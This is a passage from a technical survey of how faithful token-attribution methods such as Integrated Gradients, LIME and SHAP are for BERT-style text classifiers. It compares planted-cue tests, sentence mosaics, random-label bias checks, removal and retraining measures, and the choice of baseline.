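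The paper's wording suggests that the path shortened the word embeddings. It multiplies the gradient by the "input word embedding", and to build a baseline it replaces the "embedded inputs" of all but the special tokens, with no mention of position embeddings. So layer normalisation is the likeliest cause of the match, but this is an inference, and the published description doesn't establish which vectors the path shortened. A convergence gap for the zero baseline would help to identify them, since it should be nearly as large as the total if the whole sum was scaled.

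### How artificial the cues are

Bastings and colleagues used a single trained model for each set-up, so their tables report no margin of error. A difference such as 0.71 against 0.79 could disappear with another training run, though 0.99 against 0.29 probably wouldn't. They tested only two-label tasks in English, and only cues made of particular tokens. They expect that other cues or model sizes could give different results.

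The invented tokens may also favour some methods. "Zeroa" did not appear in BERT's pretraining, so the model learns its embedding entirely from the planted examples. That could make its gradient stand out more than that of an ordinary word that has become a shortcut, though the study doesn't test this.

In Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, the criticism is that earlier planted cues were "extreme cases". Their own cues are the names of real actors in IMDB reviews. They picked one actor to appear in positive reviews and another to appear in negative ones, and trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to choose between the two labels. They cut the reviews down to two sentences around the name. With the cue in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy changed like this:

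| Reviews | Original actor | Actor linked to the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% |

When 1% of the training reviews contained a cue, the model misclassified every review with the "wrong" actor. An actor who appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews, and with the expected label only 80% of the time, still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether the model used the names by changing its internal activity. They stored the activity that the "negative" actor's name caused in a few components, then inserted it while the model processed the same review with a neutral name. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. The evidence suggests that some late attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, react to the name and push the prediction towards a label before the model has processed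 the whole review.

Such cues are closer to what a developer might face, but they make it less certain which tokens decided a prediction. At 0.3%, the actor's name changes some predictions and leaves many unchanged, so a method that ranks "dull" above the name in a particular review could be right, whereas ranking any token above "zeroa" is always wrong.

### Mosaics of labelled sentences

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) builds its test from real sentences without changing the training data. It joins sentences with different labels into one text, a "mosaic", and applies an explanation method to one of the labels. If a mosaic contains two positive and two negative sentences and the method explains "positive", positive scores should fall in the positive sentences and negative scores in the negative ones.

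Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the amounts of positive and negative score in the sentences with the target label, and $N^+$ and $N^-$ the amounts in the others, all counted as sizes without a minus sign. Each sentence's amount is divided by its number of tokens, so that long sentences don't dominate. The result is the share of the scores that falls where it should:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{T^+ + N^-}{T^+ + T^- + N^+ + N^-}.$$

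For example, if the four amounts are 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, the result is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for SST-2 (the dataset called SST2 above), IMDB and Emotion, a collection of tweets with six labels. They used 1,746, 7,014 and 1,202 mosaics respectively, with two reviews per mosaic for IMDB and four sentences for the others. They included only sentences that the classifier labelled correctly by themselves. For Integrated Gradients, they added steps until the convergence gap was below 1% of the total. The average results were:

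| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from [UNK] | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients performed best overall, although LIME beat it on IMDB. It did quite well with all five special tokens tested as baselines, and [UNK] gave the highest average and the smallest spread. The experiments did not include the zero vector, which was considered meaningless for text.

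Two of their checks make the result more convincing. When they replaced the trained SST-2 classifier with one that had random weights, the average score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the high score depends on what the classifier learned. They also repeated one sentence several times within a mosaic and compared the token rankings of the copies. Agreement was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect, so a sentence's place in the mosaic had little effect on the rankings.

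The "known answer" is still weaker here than with a planted cue. A sentence's label is the one the classifier should find evidence for, but a positive review can contain complaints, and the classifier may respond to them. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge this. The test also doesn't identify which word in a sentence matters. A method that put its whole positive score on "the" in each positive sentence would do as well as one that put it on "charming". Texts that are half positive and half negative may also be rare in the training data, so the classifier could process them unusually.

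### When no token should matter

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead trained classifiers on data with no decisive tokens, using meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. The token a method ranks highest should then be equally likely to appear at any position, and no token should rank highest more often than its frequency warrants. Any consistent preference for a position or token is a bias of the method, the model or both.

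The researchers made three datasets. The first mixed "table", "the" and full stops, the second mixed full stops and commas, and the third arranged a fixed set of punctuation marks in random orders. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, ten times on each dataset with different random starting points. As intended, the classifiers performed at about chance level.

The table shows how unevenly each method's top tokens were spread over the 20 positions. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread and at most 1:

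| Method | BERT: words | BERT: two marks | BERT: many marks | ModernBERT: words | ModernBERT: two marks | ModernBERT: many marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

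The plain gradient was usually the most uneven. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients did much better. The table has two versions of it. The row labelled "times input" is presumably the standard method and the row above it the average gradient alone, because the standard formula already multiplies the average gradient by the change in the input. If so, the standard method was the more biased of the two.

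The methods were also biased toward certain tokens. Averaged over all six methods, this bias was smaller in BERT (0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 on the three datasets) than in the newer ModernBERT (0.15, 0.06 and 0.29). Position bias was smaller in ModernBERT on two of the datasets and equal in the two models on the third.

These numbers don't prove that the explanations were wrong. Although the labels were random, each classifier may really have been most sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues answer that different methods gave different results for the same model, so the model can't be the only source of those results. This shows that at least some methods add their own bias, but not how much of the gradient's preference comes from such bias. Removal tests didn't help, because their results were close to 0 for every method.

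The researchers then trained the two models to recognise statements about causes, using texts made of three causal or three non-causal real sentences in all six possible orders. Both models were almost always right. Since each sentence appeared equally often in every position, the top token should have fallen in each position a third of the time. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last sentence. The biases were mostly much smaller than on the artificial data, which suggests that a strong signal in the text reduces them. ModernBERT's top tokens by Integrated Gradients included causal verbs such as "made" and "changed", but also punctuation and topic words such as "climate".

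### Why the verdicts differ

The plain gradient is the best method for BERT in one study, no better than chance in another and the most biased in a third. Much of this disagreement comes from how each study turned a token's 768 derivatives into one score. Bastings and colleagues got 0.99 with the norm and 0.41 with the average. Mariotti and colleagues describe using the average, because they wanted positive and negative scores. They also list "Gradient L2", the norm, among the methods near 0.5, but their measure gives the norm no credit in sentences that count against the label, because a norm is never negative. If the classifier is equally sensitive to sentences for and against the label, the norm gets 0.5 even if it identifies every important word.

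The random-label experiment tested the gradient when there was no cue to find. A method can reliably identify a strong cue but highlight the start of the text when there is none. A developer who looks only at the top token can't tell these cases apart, so the gradient's success with "zeroa" doesn't make its highlights trustworthy for a classifier that has learned little.

The tests differ in difficulty for Integrated Gradients. To do well on a mosaic, it only has to get the sign of its attributions mostly right across whole sentences, but to find a planted cue, it has to rank one or two exact tokens above all the others. The baselines also differed, and Integrated Gradients got its best mosaic results with [UNK], which the planted-cue study didn't test on BERT. But the baselines can't fully explain the different results, because [PAD] did quite well on mosaics yet had the lowest average precision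 of the three baselines on planted cues in BERT. The mosaic study also checked the convergence gap for every text.

The two studies agree more than their main conclusions suggest. LIME did well in both, though less well on two-token cues. Gradient times input did badly on BERT-type models in both. Integrated Gradients usually did better than gradient times input when its baseline was a suitable special token, and [MASK] was clearly better than a zero baseline for single-token cues. Neither study supports using Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline on BERT, at least not without checking how the software applies that baseline.

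A developer can repeat the planted-cue test on their own data with a few invented tokens, some extra training texts and a second round of fine-tuning, and can use it to compare baselines, targets and scoring rules directly. All the experiments of Bastings and colleagues together took 35 hours on specialised hardware. A developer's result applies only to the retrained copy and to cues like the planted one. Missing an obvious shortcut is a good reason to reject a configuration, but one that finds "zeroa" may still miss a subtler shortcut in the classifier the developer uses.

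## Tests that remove tokens and watch the prediction

If a label depends on a word, removing that word should change the classifier's output. Most automatic measures of faithfulness are based on this idea. Unlike experiments with planted cues, they work on a developer's existing classifier and on ordinary texts, but the correct explanation isn't known in advance.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

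DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for comparing explanations, defined two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Here $r$ stands for the highlighted tokens, $x \setminus r$ for the text without them, and $m$ for the probability of the label that the classifier predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the highlighted tokens lowers that probability a lot. Sufficiency is low if the highlighted tokens alone keep it high, so a lower value is better despite the name.

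Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is dull and the acting is awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. With invented probabilities for the altered texts, three explanations compare like this:

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, awful | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| awful | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
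| plot, acting | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

"Awful" is almost enough for the label by itself, but removing it barely changes the prediction because "dull" is still there. A classifier can therefore use a word even when the word's comprehensiveness is low.

An explanation that highlights the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal size. DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens by score, take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. They also run the test on randomly ordered tokens as a control. The control matters because the values depend on the classifier's output for a nearly empty text. If the classifier gives a blank text a 0.90 probability of "negative", removing every word of the review above lowers the probability by only 0.08, and almost any small set of words looks sufficient.

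On film reviews, with a BERT-based classifier, the results were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. The gradient scored better than attention on comprehensiveness here but worse on sufficiency, so the two measures can rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients. They called how to measure faithfulness an open question and declined to choose one measure for ranking methods.

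### A text with holes in it

Removing half the words from a text, or replacing them with [MASK], produces a text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The output may change because the text is strange, even if those words didn't matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a uniform colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for the labels had survived. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

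Text classifiers have a similar weakness. Fine-tuning normally involves no masked tokens, whereas a removal test may mask anything up to the whole text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the objection needed a better argument. They point out that for any one trained classifier, the cause of a drop is clear, because replacing the tokens changed the output. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. They worry that on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on the random weights at the start of training, the order of the training examples and the developer's settings.

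Their example is a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves [MASK], which never occurred in the training data. Suppose two such models, trained with different random seeds, both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but the first gives [MASK] 0.90 and the second gives it 0.20. The comprehensiveness of "excellent" is then 0.08 in the first model and 0.78 in the second, though both learned the same thing about the word.

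Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from a classifier's input: hiding them from the attention mechanism, replacing them with [MASK], deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, and averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured the loss of accuracy. Hiding tokens and replacing them with [MASK] lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than [MASK] did. With plausible replacement words, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best option. That last result may have little to do with how unusual the input looks, since the new words can make an ordinary sentence with a different meaning.

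### Training the classifier to expect gaps

Their remedy is to include such texts in the training data. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. The differences between the ways of removing tokens nearly disappeared.

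They then tested several explanation methods on ordinary BERT classifiers and on classifiers trained with gaps. Integrated Gradients explained the probability and used a [MASK] baseline. "Random search" tries random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. SNLI consists of pairs of short sentences, and the other datasets pair a question or claim with a document. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points:

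| Dataset | Integrated Gradients: ordinary | Integrated Gradients: with gaps | LIME: ordinary | LIME: with gaps | Random search: ordinary | Random search: with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.0 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 75.3 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 16.8 | 12.2 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 | 20.9 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 17.8 | 13.7 | 33.9 | 22.1 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
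| MultiRC | 15.5 | 11.8 | 39.8 | 28.6 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

Most scores fell when the classifier could handle text with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tokens whose removal pushes the probability to an extreme are easier to find when the resulting text is strange. A high comprehensiveness score on an ordinary classifier therefore partly measures how easily missing tokens disrupt its predictions.

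Integrated Gradients did much worse than LIME throughout. The difference narrowed on all five datasets, though partly because scores shrank overall, and the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients improved on all five. The comparison also favours random search and LIME. Random search chooses tokens using the same score that is then used to rank it, and LIME learns from copies of the text with tokens hidden in the same way as in the gap-trained classifiers' training data. Integrated Gradients never runs the classifier on a text with some tokens missing and the rest intact.

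Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the training idea to any amount of masking. In half of each training batch, they mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%. They leave the other half intact so that the classifier stays accurate on normal texts. They also test statistically whether the masked test texts are still similar to those the model was trained on, by comparing the model's internal vectors for these texts with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts.

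Their test then masks the top-scored tokens, recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks the next batch, and repeats until every token is masked. An explanation counts as faithful if accuracy falls faster than under random masking. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, methods that work by masking tokens were more faithful than gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. Here too, the methods that scored best use the same operation as the test. Masked training did make some gradient-based methods more faithful.

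The procedure requires only one fine-tuning run, so it adds little work for someone who hasn't trained the classifier yet, but it can't help an auditor who has to examine a finished one. Testing Integrated Gradients this way also multiplies the computation, because the scores need recomputing at every stage. Ten stages of 50 steps take 500 gradient calls per text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea during pretraining, so that its text generator learns to handle missing tokens from the start.

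### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues solved the problem differently, with a method they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They score the pixels in every training and test image, blank out the top-scored ones, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the scores identified the informative pixels, the new network should do worse than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels blanked out.

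An artificial dataset shows why they consider retraining necessary. Only four of its 16 inputs carry information. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the twelve useless inputs were gone.

On three large image collections, Integrated Gradients (with a black baseline and 25 steps) and the plain gradient both did worse than random removal after retraining, at every removal level from 10% to 90%. Both had seemed to work without retraining. Squaring the scores before ranking the pixels lifted the methods slightly above random. Squaring discards the sign, so part of the poor result may come from treating strong evidence against a class as unimportant.

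One drawback of ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one whose explanations are being tested. The method also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. And a good ROAR score doesn't guarantee that an explanation contains information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished attribution maps with operations that used neither the model nor the data, and so could not add information about the model, yet the scores often improved. They trace this to a bias towards blurry maps. This fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A retrained network can presumably infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours.

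Redundancy, which is common in text, is another difficulty. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful explanation might highlight "great" because the classifier relied on it. A new classifier trained on texts without such words can learn to use "liked" and be just as accurate, so the explanation looks useless. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore recompute the scores with each retrained classifier before they mask more tokens. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should highlight "liked", and the next round removes it. On medical records of diabetes patients, which contain many repetitions, only this recursive version showed that the gradient was faithful.

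They applied it to eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an older recurrent network, and masked 10% of the tokens at a time. No method was consistently best. The results depended on both the model and the task, which they say contradicts earlier evaluations in computer vision. They judged that Integrated Gradients was rarely worth the extra computation compared with the plain gradient.

That conclusion applies only to a baseline of zeros, the only one Madsen and colleagues used. The planted-cue experiments showed that this baseline can do much worse in BERT than [MASK], so the retraining result is weak evidence about Integrated Gradients with a better baseline. Repeating the test with [MASK] would be laborious, because testing removal levels from 10% to 90% takes nine retrained classifiers for each explanation method, or 45 with five random seeds. According to the later study of masked training,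 retraining can also easily leak the correct label. If the explanations depend on the label, so does the pattern of masks, and a new classifier can learn to predict the label from that pattern.

### The filler is a baseline too

Whether testers delete a token or replace it with something else, they are deciding how to represent a missing word, and that decision can bias the test. Users of Integrated Gradients make the same decision when they choose a baseline.

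*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with linear models. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input (1, 5). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ matters more under this test. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, 3 and 5, while the gradient gives 3 and 1, which is the wrong order for this test. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one feature at a time, the output changes by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, and the gradient has the right order. The paper proves the general result that the zero filler favours Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, while the noise filler favours plain gradients.

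They found the same instability in real networks. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on ImageNet photographs, using an older image network, a vision transformer and 11 fillers, including zeros, noise, average colours and shuffled patches. When they removed the top-scored pixels step by step, the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the filler. It changed much less when they started from an image made only of filler and put the top-scored pixels back. But about 80% of the score in that version came from images very unlike the training data, so they consider its stability misleading. Fillers that erased more information also made the images less like the training data. They propose a filler image built separately for each network so that the network's last internal layer outputs zeros. This reduces the conflict between erasing information and keeping images realistic,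 but doesn't remove it.

All their evidence is from images, and the proof doesn't apply directly to text. Consider a classifier that adds up one weight per word: 3 for "dull", 0.5 for "film" and 1 for [MASK]. Masking "dull" lowers the score by 2, and masking "film" raises it by 0.5. With a filler of weight 0, replacing "dull" lowers the score by 3 and replacing "film" lowers it by 0.5. Changing the filler shifts every word's result by the same amount, so the order stays the same, but "film" switches between evidence for the label and evidence against it. In a transformer, the effect of [MASK] also depends on the words around it, so the order can change too. In the planted-cue experiments, LIME's success varied with whether it replaced words with [UNK] or [MASK] or deleted them.

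The image results suggest some caution about sufficiency. Keeping only the top 10% of tokens resembles starting from an image made of filler, since the classifier gets mostly gaps. Comprehensiveness at 10% removes only those tokens and leaves the other 90% in place.

A test becomes partly circular when its filler is the same as the attribution baseline. Attributions from a [MASK] baseline divide up the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for a row of [MASK] tokens. A masking test that replaces every token measures the same difference. If the classifier leans towards "positive" on a row of [MASK] tokens, this affects both the attributions and the test, and their agreement can be mistaken for faithfulness. The gradient's norm doesn't use [MASK], so it doesn't have this advantage. If a [MASK] baseline beats a [PAD] baseline in a masking test, the reason may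 therefore be that it matches the filler. A tester can check by repeating the comparison with deleted or hidden tokens. Using a language model to fill the gaps avoids [MASK], but near "the acting is awful" it may replace "dull" with "boring", so the negative evidence remains. Picard and colleagues raise the same concern about image generators that would replace a snowy background with more snow.

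### Scrambled weights and whole sentences

One check leaves the text unchanged and replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers. If an explanation reflects the classifier, it should change too. KeyBERT always fails this check because it doesn't use the classifier.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, ran this check on four transformers and three datasets: film reviews, medical abstracts, and Wikipedia articles with a neutral or promotional tone. They kept the trained encoder and scrambled only the layers above it. For each text, they compared the top quarter of the tokens before and after scrambling, where little overlap is good. They also compared the top quarter between two classifiers trained identically except for their random starting weights, where a large overlap is supposed to be good. Then they repeated both comparisons with whole sentences instead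 of tokens.

With SHAP, sentences usually did better than tokens on both tests. For BERT on film reviews, the two trained classifiers had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of the texts, but never the same top quarter of tokens. After scrambling, the top sentences did not overlap with the original ones in 49% of the texts, compared with 8% for tokens.

Summing Integrated Gradients' token scores by sentence made the two trained classifiers agree more in most cases. But it also raised the overlap with the scrambled classifier in 10 of 12 cases, so the sentence scores depended less on what the top layers had learned. Summing can't be the only reason, because SHAP's scores mostly overlapped less when summed the same way.

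The results of both checks can mislead. A small overlap between the two trained classifiers' explanations may reflect real differences between the classifiers, as with the retrained register classifiers. In the other check, one scrambled classifier happened to label 94% of the Wikipedia articles correctly and agreed with the trained version on 97% of them, so some overlap in their explanations was to be expected. Passing the scrambling check shows that the scores depend on the weights, but not that they identify the right words.

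Zafar and colleagues also measured how much of a text they had to remove, in order of importance, before the predicted label changed. Lower is better. These are the percentages for BERT:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, tokens | 15 | 25 | 38 |
| Integrated Gradients, tokens | 39 | 26 | 40 |
| SHAP, sentences | 61 | 55 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients, sentences | 78 | 60 | 67 |

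SHAP clearly beat Integrated Gradients on film reviews but only just on the other two datasets. SHAP itself works by replacing tokens and rerunning the classifier, so a removal test suits it. Unsurprisingly, sentences did much worse than tokens, because removing a sentence for the sake of one word counts all its other words as removed too. People labelling the same kinds of text, by contrast, did slightly better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted tokens, although neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

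### Measures that don't measure the same thing

Sarpong and Commey note that researchers using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that studies should state theirs.

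The tests also measure different properties, and none is a mistaken version of another. In the worked example, "awful" appears decisive under sufficiency but irrelevant under comprehensiveness. Recomputing the scores after every removal favors methods that can find the next clue, while removing tokens in a fixed order favors methods whose initial ranking of all the clues was correct. Testing a retrained classifier shows which words are informative about the label in the data, while testing the unchanged classifier shows which words affect its predictions. A "faithfulness" score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the filler, the share of tokens removed and the model tested.

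### Single tokens, pairs and spans

All these tests remove a set of tokens, so they don't show whether the tokens work together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that score single tokens from those that score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans. In automated fact-checking, for example, the top tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A pair can show the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence, which that list omits. The work on these three types, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at a conference in April 2025, proposes a common framework for evaluating them on several properties.

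The usual comprehensiveness score gives a highlighted pair no credit for being a pair. Removing "not" and "good" as a pair produces the same text as removing them as two separate tokens. To find out whether they interact, a tester has to run the classifier on all four combinations. In the earlier model $F(n, g) = g - 2ng$, the interaction is

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0) = -1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = -2.$$

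If the words acted independently, the result would be 0, so the −2 comes from combining them. "Good" contributes +1 by itself, but its Integrated Gradients score of 0 doesn't show this.

Testing every pair of tokens soon requires a lot of computation, since a 400-token text has 79,800 pairs. A fair comparison between explanations that select pairs and those that select single tokens must also remove the same number of tokens for each. Ten pairs can cover 20 tokens, so removing them will usually lower the probability more than removing ten single tokens, regardless of which explanation is more faithful.

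### Acting on a removal score

Suppose a moderation classifier gives a post a 0.95 probability of being toxic. Masking "idiot" lowers this to 0.20, while masking any other single word changes it by at most 0.03. The classifier's output for this post therefore depends heavily on whether that position contains "idiot" or [MASK]. This is evidence about the classifier itself, which agreement with human annotators can't provide. If deleting the word has a similar effect, the drop probably isn't due to the choice of [MASK] as the replacement.

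Masking compares "idiot" only with a gap, so it doesn't show that the classifier has understood the insult, or that the post would have passed with a milder word. To test how the classifier treats the insult, a moderator can replace "idiot" with "genius" or "teacher". If the classifier also labels "You genius" as toxic, it is probably reacting to the form of the sentence and not just to the insult.

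## Comparisons of baselines and paths on transformer classifiers

Researchers also use removal tests to choose among versions of Integrated Gradients. In the fullest recent comparison, Aghababaei and colleagues used them to configure the method for BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals), with positive scores for motivated language and negative scores for the opposite. The team varied the baseline and the number of steps, compared Integrated Gradients with three other methods, and asked psychologists to judge the highlighted text.

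### Four baselines, 50 to 1,000 steps

They sampled texts from four collections:

| Collection | Texts | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Covid-19 | 1,600 | 25–64 |
| Sentences from IMDB reviews | 1,500 | 1–49 |
| Sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression | 1,335 | 5–40 |
| Very short tweets | 300 | 2–14 |

The baselines were zero, [MASK], [PAD] and the mean of the model's input embeddings. For the removal tests, the researchers ranked tokens by their absolute scores and measured the absolute change in the output, so a token that lowered the agency score counted as much as one that raised it.

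All four baselines gave similar results, but [MASK] was consistently a little worse than the others. Removing its top tokens changed the output least, and keeping only a few of them preserved it least. The researchers report that the difference was statistically significant, though even a small difference can be significant with 4,735 texts.

The [MASK] baseline had the lowest approximation error, zero came close, and [PAD] and the mean had the highest. Approximation error is the convergence gap divided by the total that the scores should sum to. It measures only how accurately the integral is approximated, so [MASK] can do best on it and still do worst on removal.

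Increasing the number of steps reduced the approximation error up to about 300 steps, but the removal results were almost identical from 50 steps to 1,000. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline with 300 steps because that baseline did well on both kinds of measure and the model's output for it was usually closest to 0. Fifty steps would apparently have been enough for a user who needs only the token ranking.

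### What the psychologists rated

The researchers processed the raw scores before three psychologists rated the highlights. They added up the scores for the pieces of each split word and set to zero every score whose sign differed from that of the whole text. They also merged the scores of grammatically linked words, because "not" often received most of the score in phrases such as "not lazy". Finally, they hid all scores below the average.

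The psychologists took 200 texts that BERTAgent had given a clearly positive or negative score. They excluded 22 because at least one of them thought the model had the sign wrong. For the other 178, they rated how much of the agentic language was highlighted and how much of the highlighting was a false alarm, each on a scale of none, some, many or all. The highlights covered the agentic language well in most texts, and about 20% of texts had false alarms. The highlights were better for short texts and for texts with strong agency scores.

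Two of the psychologists agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 for hits, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third agreed much less with either of them (0.21 and 0.27), so the 20% depends partly on the rater.

Aghababaei and colleagues treat the false alarms as hallucinations of the model. But the ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show whether BERTAgent used those words or the attribution method was wrong. The study also left out the texts that BERTAgent got wrong, the ones a developer would most want explained.

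In a second human study, people who had written 802 short appeals on social issues, along with other readers, marked the passages they thought most likely to move others to act. Even when they marked only a small part of a sentence, the marked words had over 40% of the highest agency score possible for that many words. Randomly chosen words scored about two fifths as much as the marked ones. This supports the psychologists' theory that agency matters in such appeals and suggests that the scores contain some real information about agency.

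### Keywords from an overfitted classifier

BERTAgent's developers had a large labelled dataset, but many concepts in psychology have only a few hundred labelled texts. For such small datasets, Aghababaei and colleagues suggest deliberately overfitting a classifier, or training it until it has memorised its examples. They trained RoBERTa on all 336 accounts of verbal aggression, keeping no test set, and stopped after about 20 epochs, when it labelled every account correctly. They then used Integrated Gradients to list the 20 highest-scoring words for each label.

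They did this because they wanted to describe the classes in this collection, not to label new texts. They argue that a classifier that separates every story must have captured what distinguishes the classes. Many of the keywords are convincing. "Boyfriend", "brother" and "man" indicate a male aggressor, and "violence", "scare" and "afraid" indicate stories whose authors had felt great fear.

But "pizza" is also a keyword for great fear and for stories in which the woman was strongly treated as a sexual object. The class for aggressors of both sexes contains only five stories, and its keywords include "walk" and "dog". These words probably come from one or two stories each. A large network can memorise a few hundred texts by such details, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show that it has learned anything general. Integrated Gradients may correctly identify "pizza" as a word the classifier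 uses, but we would still learn nothing about fear from it.

The researchers propose using the lists to build or extend dictionaries for psychological research, where a word like "pizza" would be harmful. A simple control would be to shuffle the labels, train again to perfect accuracy and compare the new lists with the old. Retraining on different parts of the data, as Rönnqvist and colleagues did with registers, would also reveal words that are listed only because of a single story.

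### Stepping through real words

The points on the path between the baseline and the text are also a problem, because they rarely correspond to words and the classifier was not trained to behave in any particular way there.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Starting from the embedding of a word in the text, their algorithm repeats two steps until it has enough points:

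1. It picks an "anchor" from the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. It corrects every entry of the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between the current word's value and the baseline's. The corrected vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

Suppose embeddings have two entries, the baseline is (0, 0), "good" is (4, 2), and the path has four points. If the anchor is "fine" at (3, 2.5), the algorithm keeps its first entry, which is between 0 and 4. Its second entry is outside the range from 0 to 2, so the algorithm replaces it with a value a quarter of the way from 2 to 0, which is 1.5. The point on the path is then (3, 1.5), which is near "fine" but is not a word's embedding. One version of the algorithm picks the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the one with the most entries already in range.

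The corrections keep the path monotone, which Sanyal and Ren considered necessary for approximating the integral by a sum. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* later pointed out that the approximation doesn't require a monotone path, although earlier sections showed that paths that double back can produce strange scores. Because it is a path method, Discretized Integrated Gradients still satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule that an unused input scores 0.

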